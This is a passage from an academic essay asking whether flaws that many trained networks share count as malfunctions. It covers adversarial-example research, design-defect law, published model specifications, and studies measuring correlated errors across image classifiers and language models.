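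Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued otherwise in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They call a pattern in an image useful if it helps to predict the label, and robust if it still does so after small changes designed to fool the network. The shape of a dog's ear is probably both. But ordinary photographs may also contain faint patterns, invisible to people, that predict "dog" and that an attacker can easily erase or imitate. Training rewards accuracy, so it favors using these patterns too.

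To test this, they slightly altered each training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, until an ordinary network assigned it to another class. They then labelled the image with that class. A person would see mislabelled pictures, such as a dog labelled "cat". They trained new networks on these pictures alone and tested them on unaltered pictures with correct labels. If the alterations had been meaningless noise, the new networks should have scored about 10%, the level of chance.

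| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary test pictures |
|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% |
| Altered pictures, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered pictures, same wrong class for every picture of a given class | 43.7% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. There, every dog had the same wrong label, so a network that relied on visible features such as ears and tails would have done worse than chance on the test. The networks must have learned from the faint patterns, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary pictures.

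Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, making training pictures that kept mainly the robust patterns. A network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way classified about 85% of normal test pictures correctly, and about 48% under an attack that reduced a standard network to less than 5%. Much of the standard network's weakness to attack therefore came from the patterns in its training pictures.

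On the selected-effect theory, a part that responds to a faint but predictive pattern is doing what training kept it for. In *A Domino Theory of Disease*, Fagerberg counts a part as dysfunctional only if it cannot perform its most immediate function, the job it does more or less by itself. A gosling attaches itself to the first large moving thing it sees. If that is a fox, the gosling may die, but its imprinting mechanism has worked exactly as selection shaped it to work. Fagerberg calls this a mismatch between a part and its surroundings. An attacker who adds a faint cat pattern to a picture of a dog creates the same kind of mismatch.

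Preetum Nakkiran showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) that this cannot be the whole explanation. He constructed alterations that fooled one network but not others like it, and new networks trained on the altered pictures learned essentially nothing that helped them classify ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that such cases exist and said they had never claimed otherwise. These alterations exploit quirks of a single network, which training did not reward. The quirks have no function, but they are not clearly malfunctions either, because the network still correctly classifies pictures like those it was trained on.

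Ilyas and colleagues found that the network designs that learned best from the altered pictures were also most easily fooled by alterations made for a different network. So the sensitivity that networks share seems to be mainly the kind that training rewarded, which a selected-effect theorist has the least ground for calling a common malfunction.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later reported that the faint patterns lose most of their usefulness to networks that learn by other methods, such as filling in missing parts of an image. The patterns therefore look less like general facts about pictures and more like something useful mainly under one kind of training. The selected-effect verdict still holds, because it concerns only what the training in question rewarded.

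The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers alter the training pictures but keep the correct labels. This reduces the problem but does not remove it. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached about 74% accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 pictures, while the best accuracy on unaltered ones was then close to 100%. They estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90%, because some alterations change what a picture shows.

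Adversarial training also changes which mistakes might count as malfunctions. It rewards the network for labeling altered pictures correctly, so when the network mislabels one, it fails at something it was trained to do. An ordinary classifier that makes the same mistake on the same picture is only mismatched. The network that resists attacks much better is therefore the one that might be malfunctioning, depending on where someone draws the line between normal function and malfunction, which Schwartz says selection cannot draw.

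### When the reward is wrong

Under this standard, whether a shared flaw is a malfunction depends on its cause. If all the networks in a class fail to do what training rewarded, they all malfunction, however many there are, but if the reward favoured the flaw, none of them malfunctions.

Critics have made a similar complaint about organisms. *Evolution, dysfunction and disease* discusses Kingma's suggestion that natural selection may have favoured traits that are disorders in modern life, such as excessive violence and attention-seeking. It answers that people either do not regard these traits as diseases or disagree about whether they are. It adds that a tendency could be part of human design and still be deplorable to act on. A developer can similarly say that guessing may not be a malfunction, but that users dislike being told falsehoods and the developer can change the scoring.

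The reply works less well for the thousand networks that check doses of medicine, all of which approve the same dangerous doses because of an error in the training data. If the error was in the answer key, training rewarded those approvals. By this standard, the networks are functioning correctly, and one that rejected the doses would be malfunctioning. No one could find the error from the training record alone, because the key determined which answers counted as right. Someone would have to compare the key with what the company wanted the networks to do.

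## Taking the standard from what the designers specified

The standard for normal function can be what a company wants its networks to do. A network is an artefact, made for a purpose that its makers can write down in a specification. A flaw is then a failure to meet that specification, however many networks share it.

Schwartz contrasts organisms with his laser printer, whose makers specified how it should perform. The printer is a cheap model for home offices, and it does relatively poorly on speed, resolution and durability. Yet it is in perfect working order, because it does exactly what its makers planned. Printers of the same model might leave the factory printing 8 to 12 pages a minute. He says that which of those speeds are normal depends on the manufacturer's specification, the promises in its advertising and what buyers generally understand they are getting. Natural selection provides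 no such standard, which is why he thinks it can't determine where normal function ends for Mr Smith's heart.

Applying this to networks is an easy extrapolation. Suppose the specification for the fifty copying networks requires each to copy at least 90% of strings correctly. Seed 17, at 61%, fails no matter how many of the other networks share its fault. A network that scores 91.5% passes, even if that is more than two standard deviations below the mean. In the class where 97 models score 40 and three score 90, the 97 fail. A single specified threshold therefore handles both the problem of common disease and the problem of healthy populations.

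The specification also distinguishes a malfunction from a limit. Suppose the developer specified that the networks should do arithmetic, but a bug deleted every plus sign from the training text. The networks malfunction when they can't add, even though training never rewarded them for adding. Their inability to read Finnish is only a limit, provided the specification didn't include it.

Schwartz's three sources can disagree, though. A printer's advertisement may list its speed as 12 pages a minute while its technical sheet lists 8, and he doesn't say which counts for more. This standard also depends openly on what people want, which Boorse would not accept for organisms. That objection is weaker for a printer, because nobody would have built it unless someone wanted it.

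### A fault in every copy

In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) agree that specification and design set the standard for an artefact. But they deny that a program is malfunctioning, strictly speaking, when every copy falls short of what its makers intended.

They distinguish two ways an artefact can go wrong. It *dysfunctions* when it does its job less reliably or less well than people can justifiably expect of its type. For example, a starter motor with a few missing teeth sometimes fails to start the car. It *misfunctions* when it can do its job but also has an avoidable bad effect, like a camera that takes good pictures but gets hot enough to burn the photographer.

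Dysfunction in this sense depends on how an item compares with others of its type. A cheap dart gun that often misses doesn't dysfunction if other guns of that type miss as often. Floridi and colleagues warn against comparing a broken dart gun with other broken dart guns, but they don't think this danger hinders their theory. Yet their verdict on a bad type is much like the one that Boorse's critics call nonsense. If every pen of some design writes poorly, none of the pens dysfunctions, because each works as well as anyone can expect of that design. Floridi and colleagues are also reluctant to say that the pens function properly, so they blame the design.

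Software is the extreme case, because every copy contains the same instructions. If a programmer means to write a program that multiplies two numbers but writes one that adds them, every copy will add perfectly. No copy can be less reliable than the others unless the hardware is at fault, so no copy dysfunctions, and the mistake is the designer's. A real example is a 2008 patch for the online game EVE Online. It used the same file name as the operating system's startup file, and several thousand computers then failed to start. Every copy of the patch had the same fault, so there was no normal copy to compare them with.

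A whole type can still misfunction, because misfunction depends on whether the bad effect is avoidable, not on what most items do. Floridi and colleagues count one model of oven as misfunctioning because it scorched the floor beneath it, while other ovens cook without doing so. They don't count cars as misfunctioning for polluting the air, since burning fuel unavoidably pollutes. They add that people may judge cars differently as clean ones become widely available at a similar price. This is close to Hausman's idea of what is readily attainable, and it has the same awkward consequence that a car could begin to misfunction because someone else had started selling a better one.

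A referee raised an objection to them much like the common-malfunction objection. If the only word processor in the world restarts whenever a user types in a certain way, there is no better program to compare it with. They reply that the program's requirements describe a more general type, and that a program of that type without the fault is possible in principle. But if the sound program need not exist, the comparison adds little, and the requirements are what show that the restarts are a fault. This helps anyone who wants to judge networks by a specification, since a written requirement still applies when there are no sound examples left.

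So the dispute over whether to say "malfunction" or "bad design" is partly about words, since both sides agree that something is wrong with every copy. The label mainly affects the remedy, because an owner can replace one broken camera, but a maker has to recall and redesign a bad model.

### Weights that nobody wrote

Floridi and colleagues were writing about ordinary programs, but their argument carries over easily to copies of one finished network. If a company installs seed 17 on a million phones, every phone runs the same weights, so no copy is worse than the rest.

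Siblings are a less clear case. If each set of weights is a separate type, seed 17 is a badly designed type, although nobody designed it any differently from the other forty-nine. If the training recipe is the type, the siblings are like printers from one factory, and seed 17 can dysfunction. The second description seems better, because the recipe is the only thing anyone designed. On that description, a flaw shared by all fifty is a fault in the recipe.

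The argument may not even hold for ordinary software. De Haas and Houkes (2025) claim in *Can't Software Malfunction?* that it assumes a program is self-contained and gives its engineer complete control over what a machine does. They reject both assumptions because programs have become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and many people and processes are now involved in creating and running them. A program can therefore perform badly without a hardware failure or a design error.

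Complete control is even less plausible for a network. When a program adds instead of multiplying, a reviewer can find the wrong symbol in the code, but no line in a network's weights shows that it can't add. In the case of the deleted plus signs, someone could at least find the mistake in the program that prepared the data, so "design error" still fits. The term fits poorly when image classifiers mislabel pictures after tiny changes, because their developers may have used good photographs and correct labels and carried out the recipe exactly as intended. The recipe is inadequate for its purpose, but that doesn't mean anyone made a mistake.

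De Haas and Houkes add on their website, Understanding Software (2025), that there is generally no single answer to what failed, why, and who could have foreseen it. With a specification, a developer can establish a fault without answering those questions. The classifier is faulty if its makers promised correct labels for such pictures and it doesn't produce them.

### Two kinds of defect in law

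Product law has long treated a fault in one unit differently from a fault in every unit. In August 1970 Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader, which has forks like a forklift's, at a building site in California. Other workers thought the load was tipping and shouted to him to jump. He did, and falling lumber seriously injured him. He sued the manufacturer, claiming among other things that the loader should have had a roll bar, seat belts, a park position on its transmission, and outriggers (arms that steady a machine against the ground).

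A jury sided with the manufacturer, but the Supreme Court of California reversed the judgment because the trial judge had defined a design defect too narrowly. Tobriner (1978), in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co*, explained for the court that a manufacturing defect is easy to identify. The faulty unit differs from what the maker intended or from other units of the same line, like the one soda bottle in ten thousand that explodes. A design defect doesn't show up in either comparison, because the plans and all the units share it. The court therefore gave two other tests, and a product that fails either one is defective:

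- The product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way.
- The benefits of the design don't outweigh its risks. A jury can consider how grave and how likely the danger is, whether a safer design is feasible, what it would cost and what drawbacks it would have. Once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

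The loader's maker had used a version of the statistical criterion, with the whole industry as the reference class. Its expert testified that no competing loader with a similar lifting height had outriggers. The maker also argued that the missing park position was no defect because no transmission made for such vehicles had one. Facts like these may bear on whether a safer design is feasible, but under the court's tests they don't settle whether the design is defective.

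The second test matters because buyers can come to expect less when products get worse. Tobriner noted that a manufacturer could often claim to have met expectations because its product was identical to others that the buyer already knew. Buyers may also not know how safe a product could be. Buyers' understanding, one of Schwartz's three sources, is therefore open to the common-malfunction objection in a way that the technical sheet is not.

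The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without fault for harm from defective products, including software, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Its recitals, in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), list AI systems as software, whether they run on the user's device or in the cloud. Member states must turn the directive into national law, and not all are on time. According to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, the Austrian government still had no bill before parliament on 4 December.

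The directive covers injury and damage to property or private data, so it applies to a network that adds incorrectly only if the errors cause such harm. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are *entitled* to expect or that the law requires. This is stricter than what people do expect, since they may be entitled to more safety than any product on sale provides. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, courts must consider whether it failed in that purpose. The thousand networks that approve dangerous doses would presumably count as such products. But a product doesn't become defective solely because a better one appears, which agrees with the earlier conclusion that language models with attention sinks didn't begin to malfunction in 2025.

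For devices such as life-sustaining medical equipment, the European Union says in one recital that a court should be able to find a product defective without establishing a defect in that particular item, if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. A shared flaw can therefore count against a product, whereas under the statistical criterion, the fact that the flaw is shared would help the product qualify as normal.

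The directive also distinguishes whether a product is defective from whether its manufacturer is liable. A manufacturer escapes liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but the product is still defective. Floridi and colleagues treat these as one question when they make misfunction depend on the available alternatives.

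### Testing a published specification

Some AI companies now publish specifications for their models. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls a formal framework for model behaviour. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well the company's models follow it. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the headings of the 2025 version, which include a rule not to lie and a guideline to express uncertainty.

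Confident guessing is clearly a flaw under that guideline, though training may reward it. A model that presents its guesses as certain violates the guideline with every guess, including the correct ones, even if every rival model does the same.

The verdict is less clear for a model that is 80% sure. A printer's technical sheet specifies pages per minute, but the instruction to "express uncertainty" doesn't specify how unsure a model must be before it applies. A developer could add a threshold, such as a 75% chance of being right, but someone would still have to decide how many lapses in a thousand answers amount to a malfunction. Tests like those of Guo and Wolfe can score models, but without a pass mark the scores only rank them, which is the difficulty Schwartz found with natural selection.

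It also matters whether the specification states a minimum or an ideal. Guo and Wolfe describe the Model Spec as a "north star", and *Claude's constitution*, Anthropic's corresponding document for the Claude models, warns that Claude may not always live up to its ideals. Anthropic promises to report where Claude's behaviour departs from the company's intentions. This standard doesn't depend on how common a departure is, since a departure is worth reporting even if every Claude model shows it. But if every departure from an ideal were a malfunction, all models would malfunction all the time, a result that Hausman took care to avoid for organisms.

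Specifications also change. Guo and Wolfe call the Model Spec a living document, so a revision could turn a sound model into a malfunctioning one without changing any of its weights. The sensible remedy is to judge a model by the version in force when the company released or last updated the model.

### Parts without a specified job

Published specifications like these describe how a whole model should behave, but Boorse's theory is about parts. Engineers can usually say what the parts of a machine are for. When a water heater leaks carbon monoxide, Floridi and colleagues trace the problem to a component such as a seal. The designer included the seal to keep the gas in, so a leaking seal is failing at its assigned job, whereas nobody assigned a job to any particular attention head in a neural network.

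A developer could say that a head malfunctions whenever it causes the model to break the specification. This works for some faults. If a head copies the wrong name into an answer, and switching it off corrects the answer, it is reasonable to suspect that the head is at fault. But a wrong answer may result from several heads that each do something useful elsewhere, and the specification doesn't determine which of them should have behaved differently. To decide that, the developer has to go back to what such heads usually do or what training rewarded them for doing.

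Damage that never affects the output is even harder for this standard to handle. Suppose one group of heads stops working and a backup group takes over so well that the model's answers don't change. The model still meets its specification, so by this standard nothing is wrong. Boorse would still call the first group diseased, and his verdict is more useful if the backup group might fail next. An engineer could specify the spare capacity, as aircraft designers do, but only after discovering that the network has it.

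Attention sinks are normal on this view if a model with sinks does everything its makers promised. If they promised good performance on texts of 128,000 tokens and the sinks prevent it, the model falls short of its specification. But the specification doesn't show whether the fault lies in the sinks or in the softmax formula that makes them useful.

### When the specification is wrong

If the answer key for the dose-checking networks contained an error but the company's specification listed the correct limits, all thousand networks would approve doses that the specification forbids. By the specification's standard, they would all be malfunctioning. The standard taken from training could not give this result.

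Now suppose the mistake is in the specification, where someone typed 50 milligrams instead of 5. The networks approve doses of 40 milligrams, as the document requires, and patients are harmed. Floridi and colleagues would have the company check the specification against what it intended, just as engineers check a program against its design and the design against its specification. Here the specification doesn't match the intention, so the company can find the error by asking its own pharmacists what they meant.

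That fails if the pharmacists believed that 50 milligrams was safe. Specification and intention then agree, and the networks do what everyone at the company wanted. A developer who takes the standard only from the makers has to say that the networks are working properly and that the makers were wrong about medicine. This isn't absurd, since a calculator works properly when its owner enters the wrong figures, but the product would still be dangerous, and the law doesn't leave the question to the makers. Tobriner warned that a jury might wrongly deny an injured person compensation merely because the product matched its intended design.

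Makers can also lower the standard on purpose. If all fifty networks copy only 61% of strings correctly, the developer could revise the specification to require only 60%. All of them would then be normal without any change to their weights, much as training more faulty siblings made seed 17 normal on the statistical criterion. This may be acceptable for a cheap copying tool if buyers know what they are getting, as the buyers of Schwartz's printer did. It isn't acceptable for networks that check doses, because the patients never agreed to the lower standard.

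## How widely trained networks share the same flaws

The fifty copying networks and the thousand dose-checkers are hypothetical. The common-malfunction objection matters for real networks only if many of them share a flaw and fail in the same place, for instance on the same question. If the flaw is all-or-nothing, at least 20% of the reference class must have it when the cutoff is two standard deviations, or about 50% when the median is the standard.

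Few studies directly report what percentage of models have a given flaw, though readers can often calculate a rough percentage from the published figures. Many studies instead measure how similar two models are.

### Sibling networks

For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained fifty image classifiers of a standard design, ResNet-50, that differed only in their random seeds. The fifty performed almost identically on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The researchers then tested them on harder pictures, which included the same photographs with heavy pixelation, blur or other damage, and pictures from ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. They ran the same tests on thirty networks that they had fine-tuned (trained further for this task)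 from one checkpoint of a larger classifier called BiT. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets.

| Pictures | Fifty ResNet-50 siblings | Thirty fine-tunings of BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
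| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Comparing sibling networks, which differ only in their random seed, does reveal a flaw here. The scores of the fifty ResNet-50 networks varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, and a network's score on ordinary pictures barely predicted its score on pixelated ones. A developer who ran the pixelated test on all fifty could find the worst and discard it. D'Amour and colleagues call the cause underspecification. Many different networks do equally well on the training task, and the seed determines which of them a developer gets.

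But all fifty networks share most of the failure. Accuracy fell by 56 points on average, with a standard deviation of only 2.4. No member of a group of fifty can be more than seven standard deviations from the mean, so even the best network scored below 37% on pixelated pictures, less than half its usual accuracy, and the prevalence of the flaw is 100%. Under the statistical criterion, only a network that scored below about 15% would count as atypical, and one that mislabelled four pictures in five would count as typical.

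D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which the training data itself rewards the wrong behavior. Their example of structural failure is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. On this view, identically trained networks should all share a structural defect, so the researchers treated variation between them, rather than a uniform drop in performance, as the sign of underspecification. Their method is therefore good at finding flaws that only some of the networks have.

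Their figures also allow an estimate of how often siblings fail on the same picture:

1. Each ResNet-50 sibling mislabels about 24.1% of ordinary pictures.
2. Two siblings give different labels to 16.0% of the pictures, on average.
3. Whenever exactly one of the two is wrong, their labels differ. This therefore happens on at most 16.0% of pictures, or 8.0% for each sibling.
4. Both siblings are wrong on at least 24.1 − 8.0 = 16.1% of pictures.

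So when one sibling mislabels a picture, another also mislabels it at least two times in three, compared with about one time in four if errors were independent. At least 58% of the siblings' errors are therefore on pictures that a fifth or more of them get wrong, and roughly a third or more are on pictures that half or more get wrong. Some of these errors may be faults in ImageNet's labels. Even on ordinary photographs, then, comparison at a cutoff of two standard deviations would count most errors as normal.

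*PolyPythias* comes close to applying Boorse's statistical criterion to language models. The researchers compared ten training runs of each model size on four multiple-choice tests and looked for any run more than two standard deviations from the mean. They found two among the fifty runs. Both were models with 410 million parameters, the largest size in the study, and both had sudden spikes in training loss. Their weight statistics departed from the usual course of training long before their scores fell, although final scores could not be predicted reliably until step 120,000 of 143,000.

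The search was also nearly too late because the two runs, though only 4% of the fifty, made up 20% of their class of ten. If both had failed the same test equally badly and the other eight had scored alike, the two would have fallen exactly on the cutoff. With a third such failure, the search would have missed all three.

The search also left out four harder tests, on which all fifty runs did about as well as random guessing. This was sensible, because runs that are all guessing can't be meaningfully ranked, but it excluded from the comparison the failures that every run shared. The networks are small, so failing the harder tests may reflect limited capacity more than malfunction, and their scores aren't enough to tell which.

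### Checkpoints and descendants

A network's earlier checkpoints could reveal a flaw that all similar networks share, if the flaw appeared partway through training. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) studied when grammatical errors arise in one small language model. They tested which sentence the model gave the higher probability in pairs where only one is grammatical, such as "The boy who saw the dogs is tired" and the same sentence with "are". The pairs covered 67 classes of grammatical rule.

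| Preference in early checkpoints | Preference in late checkpoints | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 34 |
| Wrong | Right | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 |

The model did not go from right to wrong in any class, so comparing it with its earlier checkpoints would not have caught any errors. In the 24 classes where it stayed wrong, the error was present on average in both the first 30% and the last 30% of checkpoints. Well over 50% of checkpoints therefore probably have the error, which makes it typical of them.

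Manna and colleagues suggest that the model often relies on which words commonly appear next to each other. For instance, it may favour "dogs are" because the pair is common, even where the verb belongs to "boy". But they acknowledge that some of the test sentences are odd or differ in irrelevant ways, so the model may not be at fault in all 24 classes. Because the study covers only one training run, it can't show whether other networks trained the same way get stuck on the same rules. Across the 67 classes, the model's accuracy correlated only moderately with that of older language models and of people, at 0.38 to 0.52.

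Some shared errors fade with further training. In the *PolyPythias* runs, answers agreed most across seeds at around step 1,000, when the models had barely begun to learn. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached about 0.7, then settled at about 0.5 from step 10,000 onwards. The researchers suspect that agreement peaked early because all the runs started with the same wrong default answer. If so, comparing the runs with each other at that checkpoint would have missed the error, but comparing them with a later checkpoint would have revealed it.

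Developers usually fine-tune an existing model rather than train a new one from scratch, and the resulting models can inherit its flaws. For example, the thirty BiT networks, fine-tuned with different seeds, differed by a couple of points in accuracy on low-contrast pictures, but all of them scored at least 25 points lower on these than on ordinary pictures. The larger model they came from also made them much more robust than the ResNet-50 networks, so fine-tuned models can inherit strengths too.

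*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) directly examines where language models get their cognitive biases in reasoning and decisions. It separates the effects of pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), fine-tuning data and chance by scoring each model on many biases and checking which models have similar profiles. Pretraining was the main cause, and chance made only a small difference. The paper does not report how common the biases are, but if a bias comes from the base model, most models fine-tuned from it will probably have it, and comparing them with one another will make it look normal. Comparing models fine-tuned from different base models is more likely to expose it.

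Comparing networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained network can reveal differences that fine-tuning left to chance. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The ten performed alike on pictures from the types of camera used in training. On pictures from a new type of camera, their performance varied more, and two of them differed markedly in how well their confidence matched their accuracy. A clinic that tested only one of the ten could not have discovered these differences.

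### Models from different developers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models from different companies, which differ in data, size and design, make the same mistakes. They used two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option.

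| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Nearly every pair of models agreed more than chance would predict. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models, even those from different companies. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

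Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a different measure. Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement one would expect from their accuracy alone:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option about 1% of the time, for an expected agreement of about 65%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is the excess agreement divided by the largest possible excess, 0.15/0.35, or about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability a model gives to each option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into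 five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those in its band from other developers. More accurate models were more similar to each other, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of this.

Neither study measures prevalence, and errors can be highly correlated even when each flaw is quite rare. If 68 of the 71 HELM models answered a question correctly and the other three all chose the same wrong option, the models that erred would agree perfectly. Yet only 4% of the class would have the flaw, and the statistical criterion would classify all three as malfunctioning.

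Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that no measure of pairs of models can determine how often a whole group fails together. In an invented example, three models answer four questions. In the first version, a different model misses each of the first three questions, and all three miss the fourth. In the second version, a different pair misses each of the first three questions, and no model misses the fourth. In both versions, every model misses two questions and every pair has exactly one miss in common, but only the first version has a question that all three models miss.

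Chen counted universal failures directly, using 67 models from 21 providers, including some of the strongest of mid-2026. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) made a similar count with 30 models on everyday knowledge, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) did so with 15 on legal questions.

| Test | Source | Models | Questions that every model missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | Chen | 67 | 17 of 330 (5.2%) |
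| MATH-Hard, harder problems of the same kind | Chen | 67 | 13 of 298 (4.4%) |
| Programming contests | Chen | 18 | 5 of 63 (7.9%) |
| Everyday knowledge | *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* | 30 | 362 (4.2%) |
| Colombian law | *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 | 1.6% |

Every model fails these questions, so no choice of cutoff would let a statistical account count the failure as a malfunction. They are only a small part of each test, though. One, from the trivia study, was about the colour of the label on a particular Belgian beer. Universal failure is also more common in some subjects than others. In the trivia study, all the models missed the same 7.2% of programming questions but only 0.6% of history questions, and there was no mathematics question that they all missed.

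Chen's 5.2% is about two and a half times the figure predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. The excess suggests that there is a core of problems that every model gets wrong, beyond any general tendency of models to err together.

Some of that core of shared errors may come from faults in the tests. A wrong answer key, or a grading program that misreads answers, makes every model look wrong on the same question. Chen regraded everything after finding that the first grading program had penalised wordy models. Even then, the best model scored only 83.6% on MATH-500, which seems low for a strong model of 2026.

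The format of a test can also hide universal flaws. In GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Chen found no question that all 52 models missed. But if 52 models guessed blindly among four options, the chance that all of them would miss a given question would be about three in ten million, so the absence of universal failure shows little about what they know. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions and had models write their own answers, there were 10 that every model missed.

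However, a flaw need not be universal to escape the criterion. When the options were shown, an average of 34% of the models missed each question common to both formats. For the average to be that high, at least 17% of the questions must each have been missed by a fifth or more of the models. Without the options, the average was 49%, and the same reasoning gives at least 36% of the questions.

In the Colombian study, a majority vote of the 15 models was wrong on 15.7% of the questions. A majority vote can fail only if most of the models are wrong, so at least 8 of the 15 missed each of those questions. Errors shared by more than 50% of the models were thus about ten times as common as universal ones. The models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so an auditor who used the most popular answer as the standard would often have marked the correct minority as deviant.

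Shared answers are not always errors. *The One-Word Census* (2026) had 105 models give one-word examples of everyday categories and compared them with people's first responses. On average, the most popular answer came from 69% of the models but only 36% of the people. For trees, 95% of the models answered "oak", against 31% of people. "Orange" made up 14% of people's answers for a fruit and only 3 of the models' 828. The prevalence of "oak" among the models is far above 50%, but that answer is a flaw only if someone wanted variety.

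Choosing models from different families reduces the overlap in their errors only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured an average error correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. They also found that pairing models from different families had almost no effect on how often both accepted the same false claim.

### Shared errors that come from the test

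Some apparent similarity between models may be unrelated to what they know. If several models lack the same piece of knowledge, the questions that depend on it should tend to be answered right or wrong together. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for such groups in 24 models' answers to 500 multiple-choice questions, after allowing for differences in the models' overall ability.

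Ali found a group of questions that behaved alike, but the grouping followed the letter of the correct answer. When Ali reordered the options so that a question's correct answer moved from B to C, the question began to behave like the others whose answer was C. Most of the effect came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which chose A in 81% of its replies and so appeared knowledgeable on questions where A was correct.

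To remove the effect of guessing by letter, Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model got it right with the options in all four positions. What remained was barely detectable and depended mainly on two pairs of near-duplicate models, such as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 at the same size.

The testing procedure can create the same illusion within one model. A model's answers usually depend partly on a random seed, separate from the one used in training. Ali found no groups when every answer had its own seed, but groups appeared when all the questions in one pass through the test had the same seed or the same worked examples in the prompt.

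This somewhat weakens the case for widespread shared ignorance. Two models that both tend to guess A will choose the same wrong option more often than chance, so letter preferences could inflate the figures of Kim and colleagues. These preferences seem unlikely to explain most of the agreement, though, because the effect Ali found depended heavily on one weak model. That model is also only about 4% of its class, so its tendency to guess A is the kind of trait the statistical criterion classes as a flaw.

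Ali's test couldn't have found a universal flaw, because it kept only the questions that some models got right and others got wrong. This excluded 40 of the 500 questions when the options were in their original order. A question that all 24 models miss has no variation to analyse, so the absence of groups among the remaining questions is no evidence against the universal failures that Chen counted.

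### Failures that fade

The prevalence of a flaw can also change quickly. SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning with trick questions, once reported that people with no special training outperformed every model tested. The people, a sample of only nine, averaged 83.7%, and the best model at the time, Claude Fable, scored 81.9%. The site has since crossed out that claim. Apparently, not all tested models fall short of the human average any longer, though most may still do so.

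Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, collected tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. In May and June 2026 they kept a task only if at least one of five current models failed it at least once in four attempts. They then wrote variants to make families of four related prompts, 544 prompts in all, and tested 18 models. By November, the five best answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt.

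If a single failure counts as having a flaw, at least 20% of the panel had each flaw at the time of selection. A few months later, the best models had nearly stopped making such mistakes. A developer who had accepted these failures as normal for language models in May would have had an outdated standard by the end of the year.

However, the improvement may be smaller than it looks. A task qualified if the five models made a single error in twenty attempts between them, so some tasks may have been nearly as easy for models in May as in November. The 18 models also vary a great deal. Many of a weaker model's failures would stand out in a comparison with the five best, but might not in a comparison with others of its own kind.

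Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model succeeded on every repeated attempt and variant of a task. The five best models averaged 85.8%, and the weakest scores were below 20%. All 18 models were less reliable than their best attempts suggested, by 8 to 80 percentage points. All of them therefore still share the flaw if it is described generally as sometimes failing at easy tasks.

For the best models, these failures look more like lapses than fixed inabilities. Each of the five succeeded at least once in four attempts at every family of tasks. A model that failed at random on 3% of attempts would get four in a row right about 89% of the time, not far above 85.8%.

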